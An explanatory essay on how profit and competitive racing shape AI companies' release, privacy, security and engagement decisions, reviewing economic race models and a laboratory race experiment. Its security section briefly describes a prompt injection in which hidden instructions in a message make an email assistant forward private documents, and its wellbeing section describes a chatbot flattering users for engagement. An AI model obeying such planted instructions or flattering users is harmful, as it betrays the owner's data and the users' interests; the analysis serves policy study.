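# Profit, speed and users' interests in AI product development: the evidence and the proposed remedies

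## How the pursuit of profit can conflict with users' interests

Companies that build AI products, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), have to earn money from them. Much of what earns money also serves users, because customers will leave a chatbot that gives bad answers or leaks their files. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that AI companies can pursue commercial success while competing on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

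Profit and users' interests do not always align. A company can gain by releasing a product before it has finished checking it, by keeping people in conversation longer than is good for them, or by using their data in ways they would refuse if asked. It is harder than it first appears to determine how often companies do these things and whether money is the reason.

### From training to release

Building a model starts with a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. Engineers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it works as an assistant. Next, safety testing checks for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and security weaknesses. The results inform the release decision, which is whether to release a model or feature, delay it, restrict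 it or drop it. After release, staff watch for misuse and complaints, and can repair the product or withdraw it. A new feature on an existing model, such as a memory of past conversations, can go through the later steps without a new training run.

Waiting costs money at every point on this route, for different reasons. Before training, the cost comes from idle computing capacity. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of that amount, so it owes that money whether or not it uses the chips. The loss from a pause is smaller than it sounds, because chips that are not training a model can often do other work, such as answering customers' requests.

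Anthropic has accepted such delays. EconoTimes reports that the company put off one training run for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of the model's weights, and warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a further delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted this delay.

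A new AI model soon goes out of date. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) examines GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. Using public reporting, it estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion over those four months and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to answer users. The remaining $2 billion was less than the $5 billion or so that OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The paper compares such models to infrastructure that depreciates fast, because the owner has to extract the value before something better arrives.

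If the successor's release date is fixed, a month's delay takes a quarter off a product's four-month life. The delay would cost OpenAI less than a quarter of the $6 billion, because that sum includes sales of older models that customers would have gone on using. The authors acknowledge that their estimates are educated guesses, and they work at Epoch AI, a research group with commercial ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, it is clear enough that testing time comes out of the most valuable weeks of a product's life.

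Once a feature has been released, withdrawing it means giving up income the company already earns and annoying customers who have built their work around it. A policy of "release now, fix later" is sensible for faults that are easy to fix, such as a clumsy menu, but poor for those that can't be undone, such as a leak of medical records.

### What each source of income rewards

A subscription brings in the same fee however much the customer uses the product, but each answer uses computing power that the company must pay for. The most profitable subscribers are therefore attached to the product but use it lightly. This gives the company more reason to make leaving unattractive than to maximise hours of use. Free users bring in no fee, yet Sevilla and colleagues estimate that serving them cost OpenAI about $4 billion in 2025. Free users are worth that expense to the company only if they later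 subscribe, look at advertisements or help persuade investors that it is growing.

Business customers often pay by the token, a short chunk of text, so an AI company's income rises with use. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that business customers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that customers were using more tokens per task. Business customers' share of OpenAI's revenue has also grown, passing half in the third quarter of 2026, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). Per-token fees encourage AI companies to make reliable products that a firm can build into its daily work. The companies also earn more from extra steps whether or not the steps improve the result, although a business that watches its bills can move to a competitor. The business's employees and customers have less choice. When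 an employer buys a tool that screens job applicants, the vendor needs to satisfy the employer, not the applicants, to renew the contract.

Advertisers pay for people's attention and for targeting based on what is known about them. OpenAI began testing advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that people who dislike the advertisements can buy a more expensive plan or, on the free plan, accept fewer messages a day. It also promises that advertisements will not influence answers. Critics doubt that such a promise can hold. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users can trust a company to put accuracy before profit if it trains a model with advertising income in mind. That argument concerns what could happen and includes no finding that OpenAI has skewed its answers.

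Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. The company's finance chief put it at a rate of $3 billion a year just after Cyber Monday 2026, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Total revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, so even the holiday rate is less than a tenth of what the company was earning at its third-quarter pace.

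Investors' money has also paid for much of the industry, though it is not income in the accounting sense. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Investors in young technology firms tend to value growth above profit, and Sevilla and colleagues point out that even a loss-making model helps a company raise funds, because it demonstrates progress. A release can therefore be worth more to a company than its sales. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicted that shareholders in listed companies would demand growing earnings and wider margins, after a period in which investors had subsidised low prices. Companies can widen margins by improving their products, but also by testing them less.

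### Privacy, security and wellbeing

Privacy here means a person's control over who obtains information about them and what it is used for. A company might hold millions of chatbot conversations about illness. Training on all of them would improve its next model. If the company asked permission first and one user in ten agreed, the model would be worse than one trained on all the conversations.

Security means protecting a system and its data from people who try to steal, alter or misuse them. Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email and send files, and a tester finds that a stranger can make it forward private documents by hiding instructions in a message. Fixing the flaw would take five weeks, but the product is due to launch on Tuesday.

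User wellbeing covers a person's health, relationships, money and ability to run their own life, judged as that person would judge them on reflection. What someone chooses in the moment may not serve it. Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot in an A/B test, a trial that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. When a user describes a quarrel with a sister, one version takes the user's side, and the other asks how the sister might tell it. The first version gets more return visits, a common engagement metric (a measure of how much people use a product), because of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The test doesn't measure how either version affects the user's relationship with the sister.

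### Four situations that people run together

Some of the bad outcomes critics blame on AI companies result from placing profit before people, but others have a different cause, even though critics often describe them all that way. A remedy for one kind may do nothing for another.

In a true trade-off, users lose something whichever option the company chooses. An extra month of testing a medical chatbot protects some people from dangerous answers, but it also delays good answers for people who have no doctor. A company run entirely for its users' benefit would face the same choice, and might release the chatbot without the extra month of testing.

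An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's choice that falls on others and does not enter its accounts. Harm from AI can be an externality because it is too large for the company to pay for, which leaves victims to bear whatever the company and its insurers cannot cover. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident.

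The same filing shows how a company can treat harm to others as a risk to its own business. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention, a damaged reputation and a weaker business (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the document has little about the risks to everyone else. The complaint is a fair description of who gets warned, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic in particular, because any company selling shares must tell buyers about risks to their investment. Anthropic also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

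A company that does not notice a harm has not knowingly chosen money over safety. Better tests would help in such cases, but stiffer penalties might not. Profit can still influence what the company notices, because the company decides how much to test. If it cuts its testing budget, it will find fewer problems, even if it hides none.

Last, a short-term gain can later hurt the company itself. For example, a product team might skip a security review to meet a quarterly target and collect its bonus, only for a breach two years later to drive away the company's largest customers. The review would have served both the users and the company's long-term profit. The conflict came from how the company rewarded the team, and its shareholders have good reason to change that.

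### An invented example

A company has finished a product and could spend another month testing it. The delay would cost $30 million but cut the chance of a serious harm from 15% to 5%. That harm would cost the company $50 million and everyone else, including users, $400 million.

The expected loss is the chance of the harm multiplied by its size.

| | Company's own accounts | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
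| Expected loss, release now (15%) | $7.5m | $67.5m |
| Expected loss, wait a month (5%) | $2.5m | $22.5m |
| Saving from waiting | $5m | $45m |
| Cost of the delay | $30m | $30m |
| Result of waiting | loses $25m | gains $15m |

Waiting would cost the company $30 million and it expects to save only $5 million by doing so, so it releases. Counting everyone, waiting would save $45 million for the same cost, so the company should have waited. Better testing would not change the decision, because even if a month's wait removed the risk completely, it would save the company only $7.5 million.

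The example assumes that users lose nothing by waiting and that the $30 million is a real loss, not sales that another firm picks up. It also assumes that the company knows the probabilities, treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 million as equal to losing $5 million, and cares only about its own accounts. Real companies don't always care only about their own accounts, and the law may forbid them to. Anthropic, for example, must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The example also leaves out the possibility that a rival releases first, that a court makes the company pay the outsiders, or that competitors agree to wait together.

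The example as it stands is an externality, but different numbers would produce the other situations. If users would lose $20 million worth of benefit during the month, waiting would cost a total of $50 million and save $45 million, so releasing would be right for everyone taken together, though some people would still get hurt. If the $400 million fell on the company and the $50 million on outsiders, waiting would cost the company $30 million and save it $40 million, so a manager who released anyway would be damaging the firm. If nobody had run the test that revealed the 15%, nobody could make these calculations.

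### What each kind of evidence can establish

Real companies do not publish such tables, so researchers have to infer the pressures from outside or from the fragments of information that reach them. Their methods differ a good deal in what they can establish about cause.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | That an incentive would produce a given choice, if the assumptions hold | Whether any company is in that position |
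| Controlled experiments | That changing one thing, such as a chatbot's tone or a player's payoff, changes behaviour | Whether the effect carries over to real products and boardrooms |
| Interviews and surveys | Which pressures staff report, and how they think those pressures work | How large the effects are, and what people who declined to answer would have said |
| Audits of released products | That a flaw existed on a given date | Why it was there, and whether the company knew |
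| Internal documents and testimony | What particular people knew and argued before a decision | How typical the case is, since litigants and leakers choose what to show |
| Market data | That prices or sales moved after an event | Which part of the news moved them |

There is already an example of the last row. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its six-week delay. Amodei announced the delay in an essay of more than 4,000 words that also called for new regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, so investors may have liked any part of it.

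The most serious charge is that a company released a product despite a known risk because of money. Proving it requires several of these kinds of evidence, which together must show that the decision-makers knew of the risk, that they could have waited, and that money was the deciding factor. A leaked memo may show that they knew of the risk but not that money decided the release, because a manager who simply wanted to get a useful product to people sooner would have approved it too.

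## What economic models predict

The company in the $30 million example had no competitors. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar product, and a further month of testing would lose the company another $20 million in profit as customers went to the rival. Waiting would then cost the company $50 million and still save it only $5 million, so it releases, as before.

The rival does change the remedy needed, though. Without one, a law that made the company pay for all the harm would have been enough, because its expected saving from waiting would have risen to $45 million, above the $30 million cost. With a rival, waiting costs the company $50 million, so it would release even under that law. For everyone taken together, waiting still costs $30 million and saves $45 million, because the rival earns $20 million of what the company gives up.

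Suppose the two companies are alike and the law makes both pay for all the harm they cause. The table gives one company's gain or loss compared with what it would get if both released at once.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | gains $15m | loses $5m |
| Company releases | gains $20m | no change |

Each company is $5 million better off releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, although each would be $15 million better off if both waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to wait would help these two companies, but only because the law already makes them pay for the harm. Companies that bore only their own losses would each spend $30 million to save $5 million, so they would have no reason to sign.

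Economists have studied this problem with race models, mathematical models in which rivals gain by arriving first and can go faster by taking more risk. Their predictions differ on many points, mostly because of different assumptions about what the prize is and whether rivals can respond to each other.

### Why each team cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

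The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers each get 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. When *e* = 1, the losers get 0, the same as in a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. It goes on cutting until the gain equals the cost:

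*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to the maximum of 1.

With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Because every team cuts safety equally, none improves its chance of winning. Halving the enmity, *e*, to 0.5 would lead the two teams to take full precautions. Doubling μ would have the same effect, because natural ability would count for more and cutting safety would help a team less.

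Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when the two teams know each other's capabilities. The average risk rises from 50% to 67%. The leader can then limit its precautions just enough to keep the runner-up from gambling on catching up, and when the lead is narrow, it can take very few.

Sharing the prize lowers the risk of disaster in the model. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extended the model so that the winner gives away part of its profits. Suppose two well-informed teams pledge half the prize to causes that both value as highly as their own success. Enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.5, and the paper's formula gives a disaster risk of 42% instead of 67%.

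These predictions assume a large prize for coming first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so the advantage of being first may be small or absent. There may also be no final prize, as GPT-5's short lead looks more like part of a continuing contest to stay ahead. A company in such a contest still has reason to hurry when its rivals are close behind, but it can recover from losing a round. The 2013 model also leaves out customers, who might refuse to buy an unsafe product. The basic pressure does appear among real people, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a laboratory race took more risks.

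### Releasing a product too early or too late

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a situation closer to an ordinary release decision. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product immediately, which reveals to the market whether it is safe, or spend the first period testing and release in the second. Testing catches only some of the unsafe products. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market after the other firm releases its own.

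Competition can make both firms release early even though their combined profits would be higher if both waited. A larger first-mover advantage makes this more likely, and so does similarity between the products. If one product is safe, a similar one probably is too, and a head start is worth most when the rival's product will also turn out to be safe, because an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. Similarity matters for AI because many AI products are built on a few underlying models.

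*AI Safety and Competition* finds that, in the same model, competition can also lead firms to release products too late. If testing is poor and the products are much alike, each firm would prefer the other to release first and discover the dangers. Sometimes both wait, and a useful product arrives late.

It also complicates the case for making companies pay for all the harm they cause. A company receives only part of the benefit of its product, and its users get the rest, so a company that paid for all the harm would be too cautious. For a single firm, Choi and colleagues find that the right liability is the total harm divided by 1 + *C*, where *C* is the users' benefit for each dollar of the company's profit. When users gain as much as the company does, the company should pay for half the harm. This problem doesn't arise in the $30 million example, which assumes that users lose nothing by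 waiting.

In this model, a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. If withdrawal comes too late to undo the harm, the argument for learning by releasing is much weaker.

### How much faster a race might go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. The model follows three AI labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing capacity for safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

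A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down also adds danger because the labs spend longer running dangerous systems, but in the main version of the model the benefit is larger.

A one-month delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because later profits are worth less. It also sets the lab back in the contest for commercial leadership. Gan assumes that a lab with a year's lead has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning that contest. On that assumption, the lost month lowers the expected payoff by another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

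Delay benefits the lab by lowering the danger, but with three labs it controls only a third of that danger. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by every lab would lower the total hazard (the monthly danger rates added up over the whole period) by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3% in Gan's units. Under a rule that bound all three labs, no lab would lose ground and the industry would count the whole reduction in danger, so a month's delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25%, a 33rd of the reduction needed when the labs race.

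| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing on research, and adjusted the contest until they did. The 69 months is a result of the model and depends on every assumption behind it.

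The results depend heavily on the level of risk. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the hurdle for racing labs fell from 33 times the hurdle under the common rule to 6.9 times. At 25%, the contest for the prize explained less than half of the extra danger from racing. The rest arose because each lab ignores most of the risk it creates. Below about 12%, racing labs would not settle on the assumed 50%, however strong the contest.

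The model's result probably depends most on its assumption about safety knowledge. If a month of safety research produced nothing useful, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Someone who thinks that safety researchers learn mainly by studying the newest models could reasonably expect delay to help much less than Gan's model predicts. The common rule also maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out what the public would lose by getting better AI four years later.

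In the table, adding labs speeds up the race because each lab has more rivals to beat and takes a smaller share of the danger into account. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model that divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. With more firms, more of the pool goes into speed and less into safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks) even when they expect reaching it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

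Open publication slows the labs in Gan's model. If every lab publishes each discovery immediately, none can get ahead, and the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances all the others, so each lab has to weigh the full danger of its own work. The labs then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this, since labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

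In Gan's model, raising the share of every lab's spending that goes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the labs respond by racing harder. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

### When companies would slow down by themselves

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring if it bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. According to the University of Chicago, they expect rivals to slow down when one company credibly commits to caution, which can leave all of them better off. Rivals may respond in both models, but Gan finds that the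 direction depends on the prize. When one lab slows down, its rivals also slow a little if the prize is large compared with the rest of a lab's value, but speed up if it is small.

In Gan's model, each lab picks one pace and keeps to it. Real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this, each choosing how fast to develop at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents what safety researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as neither firm goes above the threshold. Once either does, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

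A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β, which is smaller. The threshold rises at speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a firm can go. What the firms do depends on the danger they would meet by racing, averaged into a single rate:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they race. Profits grow so much faster in a joint race that the danger is worth running, and no promise to keep to the threshold would last.
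- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing at all times is no longer stable. A leader would sooner slow down for a while, even against a rival that never did.
- Between these values either outcome is possible. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and holds back if it expects the other to hold back.

With α = 2, β = 1 and a threshold that rises at half of top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Between these boundaries, both firms keep to the threshold because if either goes above it, both race from then on. This restraint is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, the danger is greater or owners are more patient.

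Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can develop a model in secret for some months before its rival finds out. In the middle range of danger, restraint then holds only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead. When the danger is high enough, restraint holds however long the delay is. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to anything they learn later. Companies that release several models a year are more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which is some reason to prefer that later model's result.

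The main weakness of this hopeful case is that the firms care only about their own profits. A disaster that ended two companies might do the public a thousand times as much harm, so the firms could race at a level of danger that almost everyone else would reject. The case also depends on the firms agreeing on how great the danger is. If one firm thinks the danger is in the range where everybody races, the other's threats will not deter it.

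Askell and colleagues set out more generally what makes cooperation likely. A company is more willing to develop carefully if:

- it trusts its rivals to do the same;
- it gains a lot when everyone is careful;
- it loses little if it is careful and the others are not;
- it gains little by cheating on careful rivals;
- it suffers badly when nobody is careful.

Trust alone can't help the two companies at the start of this section, because releasing pays $5 million more than waiting even for a company that is certain its rival will wait. If loyal customers cut the loss of sales from $20 million to $10 million, waiting would pay more whatever the rival did. Trust would matter if a company instead had to pay a $10 million penalty for releasing while its rival kept an agreement to wait. Cheating would then earn it $10 million, less than the $15 million from waiting together, and waiting would pay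 more for a company that thought its rival more than 50% likely to wait.

Askell and colleagues admit that sorting companies into those that cooperate and those that cheat is too simple. A company can invest a little less in safety than it promised, and its rivals may not be able to tell.

Slowing a race does not always help. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers who copy whichever strategy is most successful. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, developers' individual and collective interests conflict only when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers choose safety without being made to. Below it, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, so rules against it would leave them worse off. These results count only the effects on developers. If users and bystanders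 were also harmed, rules would make sense at much lower levels of risk.

### Incentives that need no race

Some of the conflict between profit and users' interests would remain even without competition. A monopolist may still neglect security, collect too much data or keep people using its product for too long. Economists have explained each of these problems without assuming that companies are rushing to release products.

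**Security.** Buyers usually can't tell a secure product from an insecure one. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applied the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars to software. Suppose a secure AI assistant costs $50 a month to provide and is worth $60 to a buyer, while a leaky one costs $25 and is worth $30. Buyers who can't tell them apart and think half are secure will pay at most $45. The makers of secure assistants can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market or stop spending on security. Buyers come to expect leaky assistants and pay no more than $30. Everyone would have preferred secure assistants, which create $10 of value a month rather than the $5 from leaky ones.

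Anderson argued that sellers in software markets often benefit from releasing early and fixing faults later, because a product with many users attracts more. Customers also bear much of the loss when security fails. Askell and colleagues think the problem is worse for AI, because even specialists struggle to explain why a large model behaves as it does.

The argument assumes that buyers stay ignorant, but some can learn. A bank can hire experts to attack an assistant before buying it, and a company with a good reputation could lose it after a breach. This objection is fair for large customers, and much of the AI industry's income comes from businesses. It is weaker for individuals, who can't commission tests, and for breaches that are discovered years later or can't be traced to a particular product. Certificates are an imperfect solution because, as Anderson pointed out, the seller often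 chooses and pays the evaluator.

**Data.** Privacy law often relies on consent, but one person's data can reveal a lot about other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and colleagues, 2022) models a company that buys data from users who resemble one another. For example, Ann and Ben are siblings, and the trait that interests the company has a correlation of 0.8 between them. Ann doesn't mind sharing her data. Once she does, the company can remove 0.8², or 64%, of its uncertainty about Ben, even though he hasn't agreed to share anything.

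Suppose Ben would need $200 to reveal everything, while full information about either sibling is worth $50 to the company. Ann's data then gives the company $50 of information about her and $32 about Ben, $82 in all. Ben loses $128 and receives nothing. The only deal was voluntary, but it leaves the three of them $46 worse off in total.

Ben would also now sell his own data for less, $72, because he has only 36% of his secret left to protect. When many people share, each has little left to protect, so the price of data falls far below the value they place on their privacy. A low price, or widespread sharing in return for a free service, is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between companies does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

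The model's key assumption is that Ben loses when the company learns about him, but often he gains. If Ann's medical history helps a chatbot recognise Ben's illness, the spillover benefits him, and people may share too little data instead of too much. Which effect is larger depends on how the company uses what it learns and on how much people value their privacy, which is notoriously hard to measure. The model explains why consent offers weak protection, but it can't show that any particular AI company collects too much data.

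**Engagement.** *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person with a reflective side, which decides whether to open a product, and an impulsive side, which can then keep the person there longer than the reflective side would like. The paper uses this model to question whether use is a sign that people like a product, as companies often assume.

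In a simplified version, someone asks a chatbot a question, and the answer is worth $3 to them. Every further exchange is idle chat, during which they lose 20 cents' worth of sleep. After each exchange, a hook, such as a teasing follow-up question, may draw them into another.

| Chance that each exchange leads to another | Average exchanges per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
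| 50% | 2 | $2.80 |
| 90% | 10 | $1.20 |
| 95% | 20 | −$0.80 |

Strengthening the hook from 50% to 90% increases use fivefold and cuts the benefit to the user by more than half. A company that ran an A/B test and counted exchanges would choose the stronger hook. At 95%, the visit does the user more harm than good, and the reflective side stops opening the chatbot. A company can therefore lose the user completely by making the hook too strong. This limits the damage somewhat, though a short test may end before people begin to leave.

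The model measures a person's interests by the judgement of their reflective side, an assumption critics can fairly question. People who stay up late talking to a chatbot may be enjoying themselves, and their regret the next morning is not obviously a better guide to their interests than their pleasure the night before. Higher use can also mean that the product has improved. The number of exchanges would have risen just as much if each extra one had been worth 20 cents to the user. To tell the two cases apart, a company needs data other than usage, such as whether people say a week later that they were glad of the time they spent.

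## What controlled experiments show

Controlled experiments can test the behaviour that economists have to assume in their models. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a game or a chatbot, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the version.

Researchers have run experiments on races between developers and on chatbots tuned for sales, approval or longer conversations. The evidence about chatbots is stronger, partly because chatbot users are much easier to recruit than people who run AI companies.

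### Two volunteers in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid online volunteers to act for rival technology companies. Each round, two paired players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5. The players then split 4 points in proportion to the steps they took, and a Safe player loses 1 point for precautions. Two Safe players therefore earn 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one plays Unsafe, that player earns 2.4 points and the other earns 0.6.

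The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only a winner or a tied player can then suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

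Suppose Maya and Tom play with a maximum of 60%, and their race ends after five rounds.

| Round | Maya | Tom | Maya's points | Tom's points | Maya's steps so far | Tom's steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

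Maya wins by half a step. Her five rounds earned 8.4 points, and the prize brings her total to 108.4. She played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so her chance of a setback is 60% × 3/5, or 36%. On average she ends up with 64% of 108.4, or about 69 points. Tom keeps his 6.6 points.

If Maya had played Safe in the last round, she and Tom would have tied on 57 points each with a 24% chance of a setback, an average of about 43 points. Her last Unsafe move therefore gained her 26 points on average. Tom would have gained even more by playing Unsafe too, because a tie on 58 points with a 36% chance of a setback averages 37 points. But if both had played Safe throughout, each would have had 55 points for certain.

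Raising the maximum risk to 90% would not have changed Maya's best last move. Playing Unsafe would still have been worth 50 points to her, compared with 36 for playing Safe, because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize.

Real players didn't respond to the higher risk either. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered their main predictions, recording them publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick a convenient analysis afterwards. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Excluding the first round, the 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

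Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simple model in which players copy whichever of four strategies earns the most, but it predicts real players' choices poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the model's standard settings, Unsafe play should fall from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. The model fits real players best when earnings have very little influence on which strategy they copy.

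The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. The lower risk may not explain this, because the groups played months apart and came from different places. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality, age and sex.

After their main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either move would then have about a 65% to 70% chance of choosing Unsafe.

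The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play, is weaker. In the fullest regression, a player who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The p-value, the probability of a pattern at least that strong if there were no real effect, was 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. It rises to 0.11 when the regression leaves out the player's first move, and in simpler regressions the effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Earlier contest experiments give the finding some support, since people in them often took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

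The more serious limitation is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so their results can't show that competition made anyone less careful. To show that, they would need a comparison group that developed the same technology without a rival.

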